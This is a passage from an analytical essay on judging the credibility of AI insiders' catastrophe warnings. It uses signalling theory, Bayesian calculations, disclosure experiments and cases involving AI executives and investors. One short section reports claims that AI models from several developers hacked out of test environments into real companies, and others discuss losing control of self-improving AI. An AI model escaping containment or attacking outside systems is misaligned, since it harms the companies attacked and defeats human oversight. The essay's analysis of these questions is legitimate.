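A signature also doesn't commit anyone to behave differently. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Amodei's signature evidently hadn't slowed Anthropic down, though he could have signed sincerely, since the letter explains why a company wouldn't slow down alone.

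### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener want fairly similar things.

Suppose a danger can lie anywhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and only the speaker knows the level. The public wants its reaction to match the danger, but the speaker wants it to react as though the danger were 10 points higher. If the public believed her exact figures, she would add 10 to each. The public would learn to subtract 10, she would add more, and soon the public could no longer infer the level of danger from her figures.

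She can still truthfully tell people whether the danger is above or below 30. The public then assumes the midpoint of the range she names, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". When the true level is exactly 30, she wants a reaction of 40, which is 25 points from both, so she doesn't care which message she sends. When the danger is lower she prefers the reaction to "below", and when it is higher she prefers the reaction to "above", so she has no reason to lie despite her bias. With a bias of 5 points, she could credibly distinguish three levels of danger. With a bias of 25 points or more, no dividing line works, and the public should ignore her.

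If Hubinger is somewhat biased, readers can still tell from his estimate that he takes extinction seriously, but they shouldn't give much weight to whether he puts the chance at 10% or 15%.

The model leaves out reputation. A researcher who expects journalists to quote her for years has something to lose by exaggerating. Coxon named a date, and critics will be able to hold it against him in 2031. But he wrote only that people believe AI *could* kill everyone by then, so humanity's survival past that date wouldn't by itself prove him wrong.

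### A calculation with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous fault, and then an insider warns about it. The reader needs to estimate how likely this insider was to give the warning if the fault is real, *p*, and how likely if it isn't, *q*. After the warning, the chance that the fault is real is:

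0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 0.9*q*)

If a fault has a 10% chance of being real before anyone warns about it, the effect of a warning depends on who gives it. A neutral speaker might warn 80% of the time when the fault is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, so their warning raises the chance to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. Someone who gains when people believe the warning might give it 90% of the time when the fault is real, but also 60% of the time when it isn't, so their warning raises the chance to only 14%. Someone who loses by warning might do so only 40% of the time when the fault is real and 1% of the time when it isn't, so their warning raises the chance to 82%. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI employees.

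| Speaker | Warns if the fault is real | Warns if it isn't | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 2% |
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.01 | 82% | 6% |

Someone who gains by warning is the most likely to report a real fault, but also raises so many false alarms that the reader learns little from the warning. A warning from someone who loses by speaking up is very persuasive, but her silence lowers the reader's belief in a fault only from 10% to 6%, because she would usually keep quiet even about a real one. If an AI company's employees risk their shares by speaking up, the absence of complaints is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

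The 82% depends heavily on the assumption that she gives a false alarm only 1% of the time. If the rate were 5%, her warning would raise belief only to 47%, the same as the neutral speaker's. An honest speaker who often misreads test results could easily have a rate that high.

Readers also start with different beliefs. In 2024, Platformer expected people's reactions to the Right to Warn letter to reflect what they already thought of the AI safety movement. That needn't be irrational. After the neutral speaker's warning, someone who was 1% confident beforehand that it was true should become 7% confident, while someone who was 50% confident should become 89% confident.

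### Counting several warnings

If two neutral speakers examine the model independently and both warn, the reader's belief should rise from 10% to 88%. If the second has only read the first one's post, it should stay at 47%, the level justified by the first warning alone. The 1,300 signatures on the July letter are partly independent, because the signers work on different models at different companies but read the same research and often know one another. Anthropic's higher share of signers may reflect whom it hires more than how dangerous its models are.

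Large companies also produce some false alarms by chance. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a one in 5,000 chance of resigning with a dramatic warning even though nothing is wrong. The chance that at least one does so is about 63%. A reader who had picked Coxon in advance and then watched him resign would have learned more than a reader who heard of him only because he resigned.

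The size of a speaker's audience is even weaker evidence of credibility. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. A similar resignation post by Jan Leike, a head of safety research who left OpenAI in 2024, got 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon benefited from growing public hostility to data centres, and possibly from what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it, and their agreement makes others hear it more often. True and false claims can both spread this way, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make Coxon more credible than Leike.

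### What experiments found

Psychologists have tested whether people find speakers more believable when they argue against their own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read the views of either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor on how much power the courts should have. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

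In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. The speech persuaded them more if they believed that the politician had a pro-business background, or was addressing a pro-business audience, than if they believed that his background or audience was pro-environment. When a speaker took an unexpected position, people tended to conclude that the facts had led him to it.

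The researchers separated two kinds of bias that this experiment could reveal. A speaker with a *knowledge bias* has a distorted view of the facts, for example because of his background. A speaker with a *reporting bias* may know the facts but be unwilling to state them, for example because he wants to please his audience. Money can cause both. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which removed one motive for misreporting his beliefs, but he could still have a knowledge bias after three years among people who expect superintelligence soon.

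Joseph Priester and Richard Petty found in 1995 that people who don't especially enjoy thinking hard examined a message less carefully when its source seemed trustworthy. An insider who makes a dramatic sacrifice might therefore get less scrutiny just when readers should be checking her reasoning.

Comparable experiments on warnings by AI employees are hard to find. Participants in the older studies read short texts about familiar public issues, and someone who revises their views sensibly about courts or pollution may react differently to a forecast of human extinction.

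### Sincere people can be wrong

A sacrifice shows that someone holds a belief strongly, but they could have formed it from poor evidence. People have given up fortunes, and sometimes their lives, for beliefs that turned out to be false. Readers can't judge from Coxon's lost shares whether a future model will escape human control.

Money isn't the only reward for a warning. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reported that Coxon, until then an obscure researcher, had a Wikipedia article the day after his thread. He gave interviews to Wired and Time, and talked of becoming an independent commentator or working for an auditor or regulator. Gizmodo thought he would have more career choices than a week earlier. He may not have wanted any of this, and he could hardly have predicted 169 million views. But insiders who resign in public now know that it can make them famous,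 so future resignations will be slightly weaker evidence of sincerity than his.

Ideology can reward people too, by giving their work a grand purpose. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argued that AI companies could stop developing their most dangerous agents at almost no cost to their projected revenue. Since profit doesn't explain why they continue, he guessed that their leaders see themselves as prophets of a superintelligence that will either heal the world or destroy it. If Newport is right, the warnings are sincere, not marketing. But giving up shares would not make them more reliable, because the error would come from ideology rather than money.

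Newport's explanation doesn't fit everyone who worries about extinction. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question specifically mentioned losing control of advanced AI. Many people in that field have never worked at a frontier AI company. Newport also has commitments of his own, since he has often argued against AI hype and might find it awkward to change his mind.

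### When readers can check the claim

Rejecting a claim only because of who made it is a fallacy if people can examine the evidence. *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI profits when the public thinks its models are powerful, but that is no reason to doubt the result, because mathematicians can check the argument line by line. The result also counts against Newport's view that such models' abilities are too limited to lead to superintelligence, although it doesn't show that superintelligence would kill anyone.

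Outsiders can similarly check some of the claims made after Coxon's resignation. Marks wrote that models from several developers had hacked out of test environments and into real companies. The attacked companies can confirm whether this happened, and investigators can study the records. Newport, who rejects most of what Marks believes about superintelligence, accepts that the attacks took place and wants companies to stop building such agents.

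A speaker's interests matter much more when the only evidence is their word. Most readers have to rely on Coxon's word for his claim that executives are more frightened in private than in public. His colleagues' replies make the claim more believable, and internal messages could settle it if a court or a congressional committee demanded them.

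## Should someone with a stake disclose it, give it up or stay silent?

When an audience must rely mostly on a speaker's word, she can help by dealing with her own interests first. The researcher whose model helped her make a biological weapon could disclose her share grant or give it up before she speaks. Some people would say she should leave the warning to others as long as she holds the grant. People in medicine and finance have long faced these choices, and psychologists have tested disclosure, the most common remedy, with mixed results.

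### Six remedies

The table runs roughly from the weakest remedy to the strongest, judged by how much of the financial interest each one removes.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: telling the audience about the interest | The audience's ignorance | The interest and any bias it causes |
| Recusal: taking no part in a decision | Her vote and her arguments | Colleagues who know what she would prefer |
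| Independent review: having an outsider check the work | Errors that the outsider can detect | Bias in what she chose to test or send for review |
| Blind trust: letting a trustee manage her assets in secret | Her knowledge of what she owns, once the trustee has sold the original assets | The whole interest until then |
| Pledging shares to charity | Most of her personal gain | Her wish to see the charity receive more |
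| Divestment: selling or surrendering the shares | Any further gain or loss from the share price | Her job, friendships and reputation |

Independent review may protect the public better than divestment, because an outsider can catch honest mistakes as well as bias. A blind trust does little for an employee of a private company. If her only large asset is shares that the trustee can't sell, she still knows what is in the trust.

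Even after divesting, a researcher may hope to work for the company again, have friends there whose savings depend on it, or have staked her reputation on a forecast. Ethicists disagree about whether to treat such interests as conflicts. Bauer (2025) sets out both sides for medical research: a hidden loyalty can distort a study, but rules written for money may not suit beliefs and friendships. A rule against strong opinions, for example, would exclude most experts.

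### Rules in medicine, finance and AI research

Many medical journals use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors on which authors list everyone who supported the work, along with relevant payments, patents and shares from the previous 36 months. The Institute of Medicine went further in a 2009 report. It recommended that researchers generally not conduct a study on human participants if they have a significant financial interest in its outcome. It allowed an exception when a researcher's participation is essential, for instance because she invented a complicated device, provided that a committee manages the conflict.

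US stock analysts came under stricter rules after the technology bubble of the 1990s. By the end of that decade, they issued about 50 "buy" recommendations for every "sell", according to Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Their banks often wanted business from the companies the analysts were rating. Regulation AC, which the SEC adopted in 2003, makes analysts certify that a report reflects their personal views. They must also state whether any of their pay depends on the recommendation and, if so, how much and from whom. Their firms must keep similar certifications for public appearances. Separate industry rules make analysts disclose their own shares in the companies they cover.

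NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asks authors to disclose their funding and competing interests. But that applies to research papers, and most warnings about AI come in interviews, testimony and posts on X. A stock analyst who recommends a chip maker on television has more formal disclosure duties than an AI researcher who goes on television to predict human extinction.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

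Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, the journal article behind the dissertation. Over six rounds, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers knew that each jar held between $10 and $30, and they examined the jars closely. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then guessed its value. They earned more for closer guesses.

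Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. The others earned more when it was too high, and half of the estimators in their groups saw this disclosed in large type directly under the suggestion.

| How the adviser earned money | Average suggestion | Excess over adviser's private estimate | Average guess | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $16.48 | $0.82 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
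| From high guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| From high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, a change that was not statistically significant. Estimators made larger errors after disclosure and earned $1.25 a round instead of $1.59, though the difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

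The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the last group's average guess looks almost perfect. This was partly luck, because people tended to underestimate the coins and inflated advice pushed their guesses up. Their individual guesses were further from the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they gained from accuracy, $236,000 when they had a hidden conflict and $255,000 when they had to disclose it.

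Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. One is *moral licensing*, in which an adviser who has warned the listener feels less guilty about misleading him. The other is *strategic exaggeration*, in which the adviser expects the listener to discount her advice and inflates it to compensate. Ferguson (2024) combined 217 results on whether good behaviour makes people feel free to behave worse afterwards. Licensing appeared reliably only in studies that measured bad behaviour, which would include giving biased advice.

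Later experiments only partly confirmed these findings. Sunita Sah, who studies advice at Cornell University, repeated the house-price experiment and again found that advice was more biased after disclosure, but disclosure had little or no effect on listeners' estimates. When she combined her results with the original ones, listeners still lost money after disclosure. In a different experiment on financial advice, disclosure caused neither licensing nor exaggeration, and it hurt the adviser instead of the client.

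These advisers all profited when listeners believed their inflated figures. The results therefore apply best to people such as an executive who tells the public that a model is safe, or an investor who predicts a boom. An employee who owns shares in her company and warns about it usually stands to lose money if people believe her, so she has no financial motive to exaggerate, and disclosing her shares should make her more credible.

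People may react to the word "conflict" without working out whether it gives the speaker a reason to exaggerate the risk or to play it down. Sah and Feiler (2020) studied advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict, and described a "disclosure penalty" in which listeners can distrust advice they should have followed. An employee who owns shares should therefore say that she would lose money if people believed her warning, rather than just mention the shares.

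### How disclosure puts pressure on listeners

Suppose a doctor recommends a clinical trial and mentions that she'll get a fee if the patient joins. The patient trusts her advice less, but now finds it awkward to refuse, because he would seem to be calling her dishonest and would deprive her of the fee.

In an experiment by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, described in *The Burden of Disclosure*, people chose between two lotteries, one of which paid more than twice as much on average. Advisers got a reward if the chooser picked the worse lottery. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports that 52% of choosers followed the bad advice when the adviser kept quiet about her reward. When she disclosed it, 81% did, even though they trusted her less. In a further experiment, 84% followed the advice when the adviser revealed the conflict of interest herself, but only 52% did when they learned of it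 from someone else. Compliance also dropped sharply when choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left.

Someone reading a warning on X can ignore it without embarrassing anyone, so they feel little pressure to accept it. A senator who is friendly with a company's founder may feel that pressure, and so may a journalist who needs the founder's cooperation for the next story. A newspaper can reduce the pressure by stating a speaker's interests itself.

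Disclosure can also make a speaker sound more expert. Sah and her colleagues studied more than 250 consultations about early prostate cancer. 71% of patients chose surgery when the surgeon admitted to a bias towards it, compared with 26% when the surgeon didn't. Surgeons who admitted a bias may have differed in other ways, and in a randomised experiment with videos the figures were closer, at 74% and 65%. An AI researcher who mentions her shares similarly reminds readers that she has worked inside the company, which could make a weak argument more persuasive.

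Disclosure sometimes has almost no effect. In a trial with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, the hospital sent some of them letters before their appointments about doctors with financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more. Patients learned about the ties, but the letters didn't measurably change their trust in the doctors or the number of missed appointments. Sah suggests that patients who are ill can't easily look for another doctor. Readers of AI warnings have a similar problem, because almost everyone who has seen an unreleased model has a financial interest in the company that built it.

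### When disclosure works

Disclosure did better when advisers could refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled. Listeners saw only nine of the dots and had to guess how many of the 900 were filled. When advisers could not avoid a scheme that rewarded high guesses, disclosure backfired again, raising their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92.

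Sah and Loewenstein then let other advisers choose between earning $5 if the listener guessed accurately and $10 if the listener guessed at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 scheme, compared with 33% when they had to disclose their choice. The average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of listeners who guessed within ten dots of the truth rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well, because every adviser who refused the conflict chose to tell the listener.

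Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of several other experiments that favour disclosure, because it was often obvious in them when an adviser was lying. People who had disclosed a conflict therefore had good reason to give honest advice. Conflicted doctors usually believe their own advice, and nobody can easily prove them wrong. The criticism partly applies to the dot experiments too, since the advisers knew the exact number. An AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 20% can't look up the answer, and may not notice how her interests affect her estimate.

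The dot experiments still suggest that a disclosure rule would help when people can avoid the conflict. Most AI employees receive shares as part of their pay and can rarely sell them, so they resemble the advisers who couldn't avoid it. Outside evaluators and government advisers can often refuse shares, and some will decide not to own any if they have to declare their holdings before accepting the work.

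### Altman's answer to the Senate

At a hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI. Three years later he testified in a lawsuit brought against the company by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival. Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

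Musk's lawyer accused Altman of misleading the Senate. AIChief reported that Altman accepted he hadn't mentioned his indirect interest in OpenAI, but argued that people understand what it means to be a passive investor in many venture funds. He had no direct shares, and a passive stake in a fund gives its owner no say over OpenAI. But Kennedy had asked about money, and most listeners would take "no equity" to mean that Altman gained nothing when OpenAI became more valuable. He could have corrected that impression with one sentence about his fund stake.

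Altman's other investments may matter more. A document shown at the trial listed his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Altman said he had recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in. Recusal can stop him from negotiating a contract with a supplier he partly owns, but a chief executive can hardly recuse himself from deciding how fast OpenAI should grow, which affects how much it buys from all its suppliers.

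### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI. In July 2024, Pirate Wires (2024) pointed out that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sold AI safety tools, and argued that the company could profit from the audits the bill would require.

Six days later Gray Swan (2024) replied that it would not audit companies for compliance and that its business didn't depend on the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

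If Gray Swan was right about its business, Hendrycks had at most a weak conflict, because the bill would have done little for his shares. Giving up the stake was still sensible, because the public couldn't easily tell what the company might sell in five years and the dispute was distracting people from the bill. He kept his ties to the people at Gray Swan and presumably still wanted them to succeed, but this gave him a much weaker reason to favour mandatory audits. Divesting before the campaign for the bill would have been better still, since critics could present a late sale as an admission. He avoided this problem at Musk's company xAI, which he advised for a salary of $1 a year and no equity, according to TIME.

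The California legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it that September. Hendrycks's divestment had answered an objection to him personally, but opponents of the bill, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, argued that it would stifle innovation.

### A fund built on a forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted that AI would soon match and then surpass people, and urged the US government to prepare. At the same time, he launched an investment fund of the same name, which bought shares in companies that would likely benefit if he was right, such as chip makers and power suppliers.

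Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that some safety researchers felt Aschenbrenner had turned their warnings into a sales pitch. A friend at Anthropic thought he was backing his stated views with his own money. His fund's spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had invested almost all his net worth in it.

The friend has a point, because someone who bets nearly everything on rapid progress probably believes in it. But the bet is weaker evidence about whether he is right that the risks are manageable. It also gives him a reason to resist evidence against the forecast and to oppose measures that would slow AI down. On a forum for effective altruists, chanamessinger raised this concern about the fund's incentives, noting that its backers seemed more interested in technological development than in AI risk.

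AI shares fell heavily in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) linked investors' nervousness partly to remarks by Dario Amodei and Altman that had raised fears of a slowdown. Every holding in the latest filing from Aschenbrenner's fund lost value. Readers should therefore find him unusually credible if he calls for slower development, and look harder at his reasons if he argues against it.

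Aschenbrenner disclosed the fund in his biography for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), which described an investment firm focused on human-level AI and named its main backers. That was a good disclosure at the time, but the fund's interests have changed. It nearly collapsed in July 2026 after losses on shares it had bought with borrowed money. By November it managed a little over $10 billion, including about $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026). A reader who knows only that he invests in AI would miss that about half of the fund is invested in one company.

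### Pledged shares

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Staff had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match.

Suppose a founder owns shares worth $1 billion and has pledged 80% of them to charity. If a warning cuts the share price by 10%, she loses $20 million instead of $100 million, and the charities lose the other $80 million. This makes greed a less plausible explanation of what she says. But if she thinks the charities will save lives, she may want a high share price as much as ever, and feel better about wanting it. A pledge she can revoke also removes less of her interest than giving the shares away would.

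The charities then have a financial stake of their own. Suppose an AI safety nonprofit expects $4 million of its $10 million budget from people who own Anthropic shares. The same 10% fall in the shares' value could cost it $400,000, so it has a reason to hesitate before criticising Anthropic, even if no donor mentions the subject. Donors can reduce the problem by transferring shares to a fund that sells them at once and lets independent people choose the grants, or reduce it further by giving to causes unrelated to AI. A nonprofit that accepts such money should name the donors' companies when it comments on AI policy.

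### Should a conflicted person keep quiet?

The disappointing results on disclosure offer some support for staying silent. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested figure 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from a person who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggested figures still influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. If people can't ignore biased advice even when they know about the bias, perhaps it is better not to give it.

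But if everyone with a financial interest in AI kept quiet, the public would hear from almost nobody who had seen an unreleased model. Employees have shares or salaries, former employees often keep shares or join rivals, and outside evaluators may depend on companies for contracts. Jacob Coxon would have had to stay silent, because he still owned OpenAI shares after leaving Anthropic.

A biased insider can still be more accurate than an unbiased outsider. Suppose a danger has a true level between 0 and 100. An outsider's estimate is right on average but typically misses by 30 points. An insider consistently exaggerates by 10 points and typically misses by another 10 in either direction. Her overall typical error is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, less than half the outsider's. Even readers who don't correct for her bias do better to believe her than the outsider, unless she exaggerates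 by more than about 28 points.

A rule that people with a conflict of interest must stay silent would require an employee with shares to do what she already has a financial incentive to do, and it would protect the company from the people who know most about it. Requiring her to give up her shares first would be only slightly better, because she would then lose her equity for speaking, as OpenAI's exit contract once threatened.

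The objection to conflicted people is much stronger when they make decisions or reassure the public than when they warn of a danger. The researcher's manager, who owns shares, shouldn't have the final say on whether her test result is serious enough to delay the launch. The Institute of Medicine similarly recommends that a researcher with a large stake generally not run the trial, but it doesn't forbid her to report a danger she has noticed. An AI company could let people without equity decide on releases and leave every employee free to object.

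Someone who can sell her shares easily and at little cost should consider doing so before she becomes a regular public commentator on AI. But an employee with one urgent warning shouldn't wait months for a chance to sell.

### What an adequate disclosure would state

"I have a financial interest in AI" tells readers almost nothing. A useful disclosure would cover:

- every relevant company in which the speaker has an interest, including rivals and suppliers, and any interest held through a fund or a spouse
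- roughly how large the interest is compared with the rest of her wealth
- whether she gains or loses if people believe her, and when she can next sell or will next receive shares
- her current employer, recent employers and any job she is negotiating
- any contract that limits what she may say
- whether she has promised to sell or donate the shares, and whether she can still change her mind

Someone disclosing a stake doesn't need to give the exact amount, because a reader who doesn't know what else she owns learns more from "most of my savings." She should put the disclosure before the warning, where people will see it, and update it when her interests change.

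The researcher could write: "I work for the company that made this model. In four months I am due to receive shares worth about $240,000, which is more than all my savings. I will lose those shares if the company fires me for this warning. I own no shares in any other AI company and am not looking for a job at one. I have signed a nondisclosure agreement. I am leaving out the details of my test because they could help someone make a weapon."

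## Do AI companies warn of catastrophe because it pays?

It is harder to work out what a company gains or loses by predicting disaster than what the researcher's warning would do to her own shares. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange after the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reported that the sale raised $81.3 billion. About three weeks before trading began, Anthropic had told prospective buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Critics have suggested three ways a company could profit from such warnings. The companies reply that they issue the warnings because they believe them.

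### How a warning could pay

A warning can work as advertising, because saying that a product might overpower humanity implies that it is extremely powerful. Customers may conclude that it can easily handle tasks like accounting, and investors may conclude that its owner will earn a fortune. The company that gives the warning also looks more responsible than its competitors. The State of AI, an industry news site, argues that naming the danger became part of Anthropic's brand and helped attract Jacob Coxon.

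A company can also gain from the laws that a warning leads to. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws against Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they made money when the legal shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the two groups didn't have to cooperate.

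In AI, large companies would profit from regulation if its costs didn't grow with company size. If a law required an audit costing $20 million a year, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 40% of it to comply. Anthropic, which took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, would spend less than 0.1%. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

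Warnings may also help a company in court. Under US product liability law, a seller can owe damages for failing to mention a danger it should have foreseen, and investors can sue a company that hid a risk from them. A company that described the danger has a better defence. But a warning to customers does little against a claim by a stranger injured by the product, and it is evidence that the company knew about the danger and sold the product anyway. According to Moran, a coalition of advocacy groups has already sued Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm.

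AI company leaders can sincerely believe their warnings even if the warnings are profitable. A founder may fear extinction while the sales team finds that fear useful. If a hundred founders each sincerely hold a different view of AI, the ones whose views attract researchers and investors will end up running the large companies. Profit would then explain why the public hears so much from them, but not why they believe what they say.

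### The critics and the companies' replies

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to use. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, using Yandle's distinction between "Baptists", who support regulation on principle, and "bootleggers", who support it for profit. Andreessen's bootleggers were chief executives who wanted "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

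These critics had interests too. Meta, LeCun's employer, was giving its models away, so a law restricting open models would have hurt it. Ng and Andreessen both invested in start-ups. Hassabis rejected LeCun's accusation. Altman had written in May 2023 that "regulatory capture is bad" and that regulators should leave less capable models alone.

The best-known exchange began in October 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of AI, which he called "a real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that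 the company had supported exempting firms with revenue below $500 million from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models.

Sacks and Clark clashed again in June 2026, after Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro warned that people might lose control of AI systems that could design their own successors. They wrote that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible. Mint's *Anthropic warns humans could lose control of AI* quotes Sacks's reply, "you want the government to save us from… you". He now accused Anthropic of trying to get its lab nationalised. This doesn't fit his earlier charge of regulatory capture very well, because capture would enrich Anthropic's shareholders, while nationalisation could take the company away from them. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thought the company didn't really want a pause and called its post "perfectly timed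 for the IPO".

In September, President Trump called the AI companies' concerns "a hoax" and Jensen Huang called them a "distraction", Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Huang heads the chip maker Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down.

Other critics believe in the danger and accuse Anthropic of making it worse. About 80 researchers, executives and academics signed the MisAnthropic Statement, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. They accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The signers included Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's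 competitor xAI, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

One signer, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but are "pedal to the metal" in private. Coxon said almost the reverse, that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Both could be right, because someone can be frightened of a technology and still hurry to build it. But if Coxon is right, that counts against the advertising explanation, because a company that used fear to sell its products would want its executives to sound more frightened in public than in private.

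### What each explanation predicts

A fact supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first, as Bayes' rule implies. The table lists some predictions on which the explanations differ.

| Main reason for warning | What the company would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Stress its models' power, and warn most before selling shares | Warnings that frighten investors or drive customers away |
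| Regulatory capture | Ask for rules that hurt rivals more than itself | Support for rules that fall mainly on itself |
| Protection from lawsuits | Warn broadly, in legal documents | Public admissions that an opposing lawyer could quote |
| Sincere belief | Warn before there was money in it, and accept costs | Warnings that change nothing the company does |

The last test is easiest to apply to the years before the money arrived. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Neither man had a model to advertise at the time. They may since have found new reasons to repeat the warning, but they didn't invent it to sell shares in 2026.

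#### Warnings, releases and share sales

Critics often point to the timing of warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the warning of "real danger" in Amodei's January essay, and Quartz wrote that the essay also read as "a positioning statement". In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politicians to Tolkien's slow-moving tree Treebeard. These and later warnings all came around the time of an important business event.

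| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's warning | Business event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | *The Adolescence of Technology* | $30 billion funding round in February |
| June | Clark and Favaro's post; *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Confidential filing for a listing on 1 June |
| 12 September | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | New models on 22 and 28 September |
| 26 October | Risk factors in the public prospectus | The share offer itself |
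| 30 November | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | First weeks of public trading |

A warning that comes close to a model release or funding round is weak evidence of a financial motive, because these events are frequent. If a company had twelve of them a year at random times, a warning on any given day would have a 60% chance of falling within two weeks before or after one. A company that sincerely believed in the danger would also probably warn more often as its models improved, which is when investors are most interested.

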